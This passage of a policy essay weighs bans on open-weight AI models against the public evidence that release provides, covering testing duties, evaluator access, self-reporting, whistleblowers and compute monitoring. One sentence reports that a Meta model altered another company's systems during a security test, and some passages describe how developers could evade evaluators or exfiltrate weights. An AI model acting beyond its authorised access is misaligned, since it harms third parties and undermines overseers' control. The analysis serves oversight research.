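Much of the evidence that bans push developers into closed programs concerns people who use AI or buy chips. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before American authorities shut it down. Gomes also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The smuggling case shows that a strict rule can push a valuable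 trade into hiding, and the survey shows that employees ignore workplace rules, but neither involves a developer that closed a model because of a restriction.

Publishing a model's weights makes it easier to see what the model can do, but it also makes people's use of the model harder to monitor. Gomes points out that programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run these models on their own computers, without the monitoring that a cloud service makes possible.

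Displacement of users therefore weakens the case for withholding mainly because withholding then prevents less misuse. In the original example, withholding prevented 10 units of harm and lost evidence worth 6, so it would stop being worthwhile if more than 40 per cent of that misuse moved to other models.

Gomes compares model weights with strong encryption, which the United States tried and failed to keep from spreading abroad in the 1990s. The comparison works well for weights that are already public, because anyone can copy them. It works less well for unreleased weights, because very few organisations can train a leading model, whereas programmers outside the United States could write their own encryption software fairly cheaply. If all of those organisations withhold their weights, nobody else can get a copy without stealing one.

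Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, and claims only that displacement may cancel the gain if governments don't provide an alternative. This is a reasonable warning about broad restrictions, but a much weaker objection to withholding a few very dangerous models.

### The 2026 dispute over Chinese models

The most heated debate about restricting open models began in July 2026, after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, and was mainly about where models came from. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* lists measures that American officials floated, including a ban on Chinese models in government systems and emergency powers to restrict transactions involving them. Officials also accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on an Anthropic model's answers, known as distillation. Moonshot denied this.

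No general ban followed. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported in October that Washington was relying on procurement bans and support for American open models, while companies built technical defences against distillation. The government also tightened its controls on chips. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (Tang, 2026) describes a rule of 16 November that requires overseas data centres to identify their end users if they serve companies in China and several other countries. The rule may slow the training of Chinese models, but it gives developers no direct reason to withhold the weights of the models they train.

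Opponents of a ban stressed access to models and defence against attacks. Writing for the Atlantic Council, JP Schnapper-Casteras cites a survey by the startup investor Y Combinator in which nearly half of the responding founders used open-weight models in their products. He also points to Hugging Face's use of a Chinese open model to investigate the July attack on its systems. The industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026), published by Microsoft, argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

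These are good arguments against keeping Chinese models from American companies. Such a ban would prevent very little misuse, because criminals would ignore it. That small benefit would not justify the evidence lost by making it harder for American researchers to test the models lawfully.

The same arguments are less persuasive against withholding a dangerous model before anyone has a copy. Withholding it then delays misusers as well as defenders, and in Commey's model, either group may lose more from the delay. The letter acknowledges that developers can't control weights after releasing them, but it doesn't compare the harm this could cause with the benefits to defenders.

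Schnapper-Casteras wants regulators to focus on "conduct, not code", which amounts to preferring rules on use to bans on capabilities. This approach works best when investigators can identify offenders and the damage is limited. It is a poor defence against an engineered pandemic, because punishing the person responsible would not stop the disease. It also requires evidence of who did what, which is scarce when people run models on their own computers.

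Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that if the United States banned open models, the world would use Chinese ones. Hedlin instead wants the United States to commit tens of billions of dollars to buying safer American open models. Hedlin also argues that the United States and China could agree on safety rules more easily if both had advanced open models, because each would be accepting comparable limits.

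The strength of the argument about Chinese models depends on how soon they can substitute for American ones. For hacking, Hedlin cites AISI's estimate of four to seven months, which could be enough time for some important defences. At the speed Commey assumes for defenders with early access, the chance that one of them has deployed protection is 57 per cent after four months and 77 per cent after seven. An American prohibition could therefore give defenders useful time even if Chinese developers eventually published a comparable model, provided that defenders had access to the withheld American one.

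### Testing every sufficiently capable model

Anthropic did not sign the industry letter, and some critics accused it of wanting a ban that would protect its business. In *Our position on open-weights models*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), replied that the company had never advocated one. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also argues that stopping American businesses from using open models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate businesses are not the likely misusers.

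Amodei proposes three other measures:

- keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China
- stopping distillation on an industrial scale
- requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed

The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers intend), and would exempt less capable models from startups and universities. A clear exemption would reduce the number of lawful models that developers close out of caution. The tests would produce evidence about closed models that outsiders currently can't examine, but the public would benefit directly only if someone published the results.

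Amodei worries most that an authoritarian government will use AI to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He suggests that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret and given only to the Chinese army and security services. A rule about publishing weights would not affect such a model. A ban on building it might, but only if somebody could find it. Its owners never meant to publish it, so a ban would not deprive the public of evidence, although it might give them another reason to deny that the model exists.

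Amodei and the industry letter disagree about whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more, especially in biology. A capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly from widely available materials, whereas developing and distributing a defence takes years.

In the example, this makes W large for biology. It may also make p × D small, because evidence is less useful when nobody can act on it in time. Software is different, since a company can sometimes fix a flaw within days of learning about it. But some biological defences, such as stricter screening of DNA orders, are also fairly quick to adopt. A government could require stricter screening on the basis of a credible confidential test, so the value of that defence isn't a strong reason to publish the weights.

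Testing can answer only part of this question, although Amodei says that rigorous testing before release should answer questions like it. Tests can show whether a model helps someone plan an attack, but much of what defenders gain depends on how quickly hospitals will install security updates and whether a government will pay for vaccines, which tests can't show.

Anthropic's three measures don't specify what should happen to a model that fails. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that mandatory tests need a ban on the models that fail them. He opposes banning open models as a category, but objects that the Trump administration's voluntary safety reviews apparently exclude them. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's systems during a security test, and Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy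 sees no reason why version 1.2 should get less scrutiny because its weights would be public.

A similar proposal in Just Security would let any model that passed testing onto the American market. Regulators could withdraw a model later if further tests revealed a flaw, though copies of an open model would remain in circulation.

MacCarthy answers the objection that banned models would keep circulating illegally. Most people get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on large cloud services, and American law can reach both. Banning a dangerous model would make it unattractive to ordinary companies even if some criminals still found a copy. He acknowledges that foreign providers are harder to reach and that regulating them would require international cooperation, particularly with China.

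MacCarthy's answer is plausible for casual misusers, but it concerns where users find a banned model and doesn't cover a developer that hides one before release. Banning a model after publication is also a worse trade-off than banning it before, because determined criminals may already have copies, while law-abiding researchers would have to delete theirs unless the law exempted them.

### Release conditions that depend on the risk

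A government or company could also choose from several levels of access. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes open release for most models but would let only approved researchers download the most dangerous ones that have clear scientific value. Biomedical databases such as UK Biobank already restrict access similarly. Other researchers could work with a model in a controlled environment without getting its weights.

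Approved downloads could preserve much of the evidence, because researchers would still be able to retrain a model and study its activations. The main risk is that an approved user leaks the weights. If each user has a 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of at least one leak is 18 per cent with 20 users and 63 per cent with 100. Approving many researchers could therefore remove much of the protection.

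The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework also uses risk levels. Developers may publish a model if its risk stays broadly acceptable even after others modify it. If the risk is tolerable only with safeguards, they can stage the release, limit access to approved users or host the model while they assess the weights. If the model crosses a red line, they suspend the release and reassess it. DeepSeek's policy has a similar structure.

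These systems work badly if each company sets its own levels. In 2025, Anthropic flagged its Claude Opus 4 as a possible biological and chemical risk. Özcan and colleagues contrast it with a version of DeepSeek's open R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. They note that these benchmarks differed from Anthropic's risk tests, so R1 may not have been a substitute for Opus in biology. But if it was, keeping Opus closed prevented very little misuse. Their later article, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, adds that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models similar to gpt-oss within weeks of its release, without presenting comparable safety evaluations.

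Zhang reports that British and American government bodies have recognised restricting the release of the most advanced models' weights as one of the strongest safeguards available, but have no clear procedure for deciding when to do so.

### Who would gain from each policy

Almost everyone in this debate has a commercial interest in the outcome. According to *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026), Nvidia organised the industry letter. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open models, and two of the signatories, Microsoft and Amazon, rent out computers for the same purpose. OpenAI and Google, which mostly sell access to closed models, signed only after their absence attracted attention. Schnapper-Casteras is general counsel of a venture capital firm that invests in AI.

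Anthropic has not released an open-weight model, and strict rules against distillation would protect its products from cheaper competitors. Just Security suspects that Anthropic wants to use such rules against Chinese companies but not against open models in general. Z.ai, for its part, helped write a framework for judging releases like its own.

*Responsibility follows control*, a blog post by a supporter of open weights, says both sides mostly agree that open weights can be risky. They disagree about when the risk justifies restrictions, and about whether restrictions would improve safety or mainly concentrate power in the largest companies.

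Statements that go against a company's interests deserve more weight. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, rejects a ban on American businesses using open models, even though he acknowledges it would protect American AI companies from competition. Z.ai publishes its models' weights, yet its framework would apply stricter danger thresholds to open models than to closed ones. Neither company gives up much by taking these positions, since Anthropic still wants action against distillation and Z.ai's framework is voluntary.

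## Can rules restrict dangerous weights and still produce evidence?

Withholding a dangerous model's weights deprives the public of less if outsiders can still learn what the model does. Governments can arrange this in several ways, some of which would also make it easier to prove that a closed model violates a ban. But a rule can do one without the other, because officials can learn a great deal about a model without sharing it.

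### Testing models that nobody releases

A duty to test before release covers open and hosted models but misses models used only internally. To cover those, the duty has to start earlier, such as when a developer begins a training run above a set amount of computing, or when its staff first use the finished model. The developer would register the model, and testers would examine it with its safeguards off. Closing a model would then no longer keep testers away, so a developer unsure whether its model was lawful would gain less by closing it. The developer also couldn't avoid a test it expected to fail, provided the regulator chose the right tests. The main weakness is that a developer can still hide a model by never registering it.

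The American government's testing is voluntary for developers and tied to public release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that companies can give national security agencies early access to their most capable hacking models, but the order gives the government no power to approve or block a launch. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, the government asks companies under the order for previews of powerful models before public release.

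Members of Congress have proposed firmer rules. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a draft that would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. These audits wouldn't depend on a release, so they could cover models used only internally. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would give the government that power. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) covers principles proposed by the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December.

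California has come closer to a duty that doesn't depend on release. Its advanced AI law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to send the state's emergency office regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. But the law lets developers choose the tests and exempts the summaries from the state's public records rules.

### What a confidential inspection leaves out

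Suppose an inspector tests an internal-only model and finds that it can guide a novice through a virus-making step that scientists thought required years of laboratory practice. The regulator fines the company and orders it to stop using the model. The inspection has succeeded, because the regulator has proved a breach that outsiders could not have found.

If the law treats everything the inspector saw as a trade secret, however, the public learns at most that some company paid a fine. Other developers don't find out which kind of training produced the skill, and outside scientists can't check whether the test was sound. Companies that sell synthetic DNA keep assuming that the difficult step will stop most amateurs. The regulator could warn them privately, which would preserve some of the evidence's value, but only if its staff realised who needed to know.

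The White House has gone further and kept its whole testing framework secret. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials finished it by their 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

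A government has good reason to hide the exact questions in a test, since developers could train their models to pass and people seeking misuse could learn what to ask for. That doesn't justify hiding which capabilities it tests for or what counts as a failure. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview they gave to large companies. A standard those developers can't see, like a vague one, could lead them to withhold lawful models.

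### Evaluators with a right to publish

Structured access could produce much better public evidence if evaluators had a legal right to publish what they found. An independent group would work on the developer's servers with the model's safeguards off. It could fine-tune the model and study its activations, but could not take the weights away. The group would publish its findings after giving the developer perhaps 90 days to fix any urgent problem. The developer could ask the group to leave out instructions that would help an attacker, but could not veto its conclusions.

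This differs from the British institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra, which depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Evaluators with a right of access would not need the developer's permission, so their findings would count as public evidence. Only approved groups would have that right, though, and a developer allowed to choose its own evaluators could pick lenient ones. An evaluator that relied on the developer for income might also soften its report. At least two groups should test the same version, and the developer should have to keep that version until they finish.

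Evaluators could prove breaches involving declared models only if the developer gave them the right model. A developer could show them a weaker version and use the stronger one elsewhere. Some modern chips can produce a record showing that a particular model is loaded and that nobody has tampered with the code. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) points out that this technique, called confidential computing, requires evaluators to trust the chip's manufacturer and gives limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. That limited protection is a serious weakness here because the developer usually has physical control of the chips. Even a perfect record would show only which model the evaluators tested, and the developer could still run another one in a different building.

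Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* makes a related case for records that reveal tampering and show which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Dong notes that cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing the weights. Such records would help most after an incident, when the developer and its accusers disagree about which model was responsible.

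Voluntary arrangements are easier to set up and to abandon. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier that year to stress-test each other's public models. Competitors have the skills and a strong motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them. The plan would not have covered models used only internally.

### Publishing scores and safety margins

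Regulators could also make developers publish their own test results, including how close each model came to the limit. Suppose a model fails if it scores 50 or more on a test of biological skill. Models scoring 20 and 48 would both pass, but an outsider could probably fine-tune the second past the limit. Publishing the margin would let buyers, researchers and other governments tell the two apart. DeepSeek's policy does not commit the company to publishing its full analysis of the margin.

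California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The report calls required transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), California trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, but lets government bodies verify their claims.

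A published claim gives investigators something definite to disprove. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company reported a score of 20 and its own records showed 48, a regulator could prove the report was false without determining how dangerous the model was.

Without a disclosure law, developers may publish very little. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta published the weights of its most advanced models in 2025 without any public assessment against its own safety framework, though the framework did not promise one. But a disclosure law works badly alongside a ban on building models with the same capability, because a developer that reported a high score would be admitting to an offence. California's law lets developers report high scores without making such an admission.

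### Delayed and tiered release

A government could require developers to hold back a model's weights until evaluators had published their findings, and allow release if the findings were reassuring. Outsiders would still get the weights of most models eventually, but the evidence would be older. At the rate in Mozilla's figures, the length of the tasks closed models can handle would about double during a six-month delay.

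A fixed delay is simple but may have little to do with the danger. Tying release to an event, such as most users installing the relevant security fixes, would be better, as long as the developer didn't decide when the event had happened. Existing delays, such as Z.ai's two-week window for GLM-5.3, are voluntary.

Tiered release, such as letting only approved researchers download the most dangerous models, has to rely on controlling who gets copies, because promises about use are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, although the licence prohibited it. They also cite research showing that fine-tuning a model for ordinary purposes can accidentally weaken its safety training, and that standard tests often miss this. Testers should therefore examine fine-tuned versions of a model before it moves to a more open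 tier.

Delay and tiers would do little to reveal hidden models, since both apply only to models that developers offer for release. They might slightly reduce the number of hidden models, because a developer with a doubtful model could apply for a restricted tier instead of having to either publish it or hide it.

### Lower penalties for developers that report themselves

A developer that discovers a prohibited capability might come forward if the law made confessing cheaper than staying silent. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Kaplow and Shavell propose charging anyone who confesses a guaranteed penalty equal to, or slightly below, the expected penalty for staying silent. In the invented example used earlier, a developer hiding a closed model had a 30 per cent chance of paying 100, so the government would charge about 30 for a confession. Deterrence hardly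 changes, because the expected penalty for breaking the rule stays about the same, and the government saves the expense of investigating the people who confess.

AI developers would need a bigger discount, because a developer that confesses would normally lose the model as well. Suppose the hidden model is worth 40 and the developer has already earned 25 of that. Confessing costs it the remaining 15 plus the fine, while the expected penalty for staying silent is 30, so it will confess only if the fine is below 15. If it has not yet earned any of the 40, confessing costs more than staying silent even with no fine. But if inspections raise the chance of proof to 50 per cent, the expected penalty rises to 50, and the developer will confess if the fine is below 10. Leniency therefore works better alongside inspections than as a replacement for them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier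 AI* (2025) also concludes that self-reporting doesn't remove the need for outside oversight.

The government could also let a developer that confessed keep using the model under supervision. In the earlier example about testing, a developer avoided the test if it thought the chance of failure was above two thirds, because a failure left it with nothing. If supervised use after a failure were worth more than 10 to the developer, it would do better to take the test, no matter how likely it was to fail. But the prohibited model would continue to exist. A company could also build one deliberately and then confess so that it could keep using it, and a regulator would find it hard to tell whether the company had built it by accident.

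The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency can waive the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own audit, reports it promptly and corrects it, though the agency may still take back any profit from the violation. The policy rewards companies for looking for problems. A similar policy for AI would inform the public only if the regulator published what developers reported.

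### Protecting employees who report hidden models

Employees are the most likely source of evidence about an undeclared model. A law can forbid companies from punishing staff who report one and give staff a safe way to reach the regulator. The United Nations paper lists such protection among the main ways to verify AI, because employees can confirm or contradict what their employer says. SB 53 protects employees who work on managing the most serious risks when they report dangers to the authorities, but staff in other jobs may also know about an undeclared model.

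The chance that someone reports a prohibited model depends on how many people know about it. If 50 employees know and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 64 per cent. With 10 employees, it is 18 per cent. A developer could reduce the risk of a report by keeping the team small, or by telling most of the staff that a model exists but not what it can do. Either measure would slow the project down, which is itself a useful deterrent.

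A report to a regulator can lead to an inspection, but the public may never hear of it. Protecting disclosures to journalists as well would produce more public evidence, but could reveal dangerous details. Such protection is unlikely to cover secret military programs. Chinese officials have discussed treating leaks of proprietary models as national security offences, so disclosures there may become less protected.

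### What the United States and China could check

A regulator can order a company in its own country to admit inspectors, but a government can't order a rival government to do so, and each government may fear what the other's inspectors would learn. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, looks for ways to work within these limits. It starts by turning broad aims into checkable claims. For example, "we develop AI responsibly" is too vague to verify, but "this data centre ran no training above 10^26 operations last month" is specific enough to try to verify.

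Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Site inspections would be an example of oversight, a cryptographic record of which model ran could serve as a proof, and monitoring equipment in a data centre would be part of the infrastructure. Shih and colleagues caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that the two countries would need further research, testing and talks with officials and industry to find arrangements both could accept.

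*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades dozens of measures by whether the technology for them exists.

| Readiness | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High | No technological obstacle | Reporting of capabilities, outside evaluations, protected channels for whistleblowers, structured access, inspections of data centres |
| Medium | Needs significant effort | Defining capability thresholds, placing auditors inside companies, securing weights against theft |
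| Low | No working prototype, or important details undefined | Chips that verify their own location, chips that monitor how people use them, models that resist fine-tuning |

The grades are preliminary and cover only technology, so a high grade for inspections doesn't mean an army would allow them. Most of the measures in the top row depend on people, so they are available now but intrusive. Defining capability thresholds gets only a medium grade, so a capability prohibition would have problems even if both governments welcomed inspectors.

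In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, similarly says that tools for checking what a data centre is computing are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work. Demand for such tools is growing. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, amodo reports that leading figures from the major AI developers asked the American government in July to support work on them.

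Even if these tools worked perfectly, they would produce little public evidence. They are meant to let each government confirm a few narrow claims while the weights stay hidden. China might confirm that an American company had done no prohibited training without learning anything about what the company's existing models could do, and the public would learn even less. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a similarly limited system, which would notify the other government of incidents that threaten national security.

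### Monitoring large computing facilities

Training a leading model takes so many chips that it is hard to do in secret. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the number at 10,000 to 100,000, whereas a few chips are enough to run the finished model. The paper proposes an agreement based on this difference, under which governments would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory and forbid training runs above a set amount of computing. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of more advanced AI.

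This would make undeclared models much easier to detect, because inspectors could notice a forbidden training run without a tip from an employee. But it would reveal only how much computing a developer had used, not what the model could do. Inspectors might also miss smuggled chips that had no records, or chips that an army kept at a secret site. Barnett suggests that satellite images, electricity use and purchase records could partly make up for not having access to such sites. A government would also struggle to recruit top researchers into a secret program without anyone noticing, because there are still relatively few of them.

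A computing threshold also goes out of date. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^25 in about two years at the slower rate, or in about seven months at the faster one. Governments would have to keep lowering the threshold and monitor smaller and smaller facilities, or restrict the research that makes training more efficient. Developers might also learn to spread one training run across many small sites, each below the size that inspectors monitor.

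### Models that already exist

All of this is much easier before anyone has trained a dangerous model. Barnett argues that afterwards, nobody can prove to another government that every copy of the weights is gone. Ordinary training puts copies on many chips and saves earlier versions. Tamper-proof logs would help, but someone with access to the hardware might still extract the weights by measuring its physical signals, and the developer would be in the best position to do this.

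A developer that confessed to building a prohibited model and deleted it would therefore remain under suspicion. Barnett suggests monitoring how people use AI chips as well as how they train models. Inspectors would look for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons, or check that the chips ran only approved models. They would have to monitor even small groups of chips if those could run the dangerous model, and Barnett doubts this is practical. Monitoring might also start only after someone had copied the weights.

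Barnett therefore wants governments to start collecting information now. The minimum would be compulsory reporting of capabilities, incidents and chip stocks, and protection for whistleblowers. Further options include outside audits, staff interviews and permanent inspectors like those the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at American power plants. Without such measures, a company could train and release a very dangerous model before any official knew it existed.

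The deletion problem also affects how evaluators should get access. If a developer shares weights with a limited group, the authorities may be able to stop a leak from spreading, but Barnett thinks it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made further copies. Evaluators of the most dangerous models should therefore work on the developer's own servers, even though this gives them less independence than downloading the weights would.
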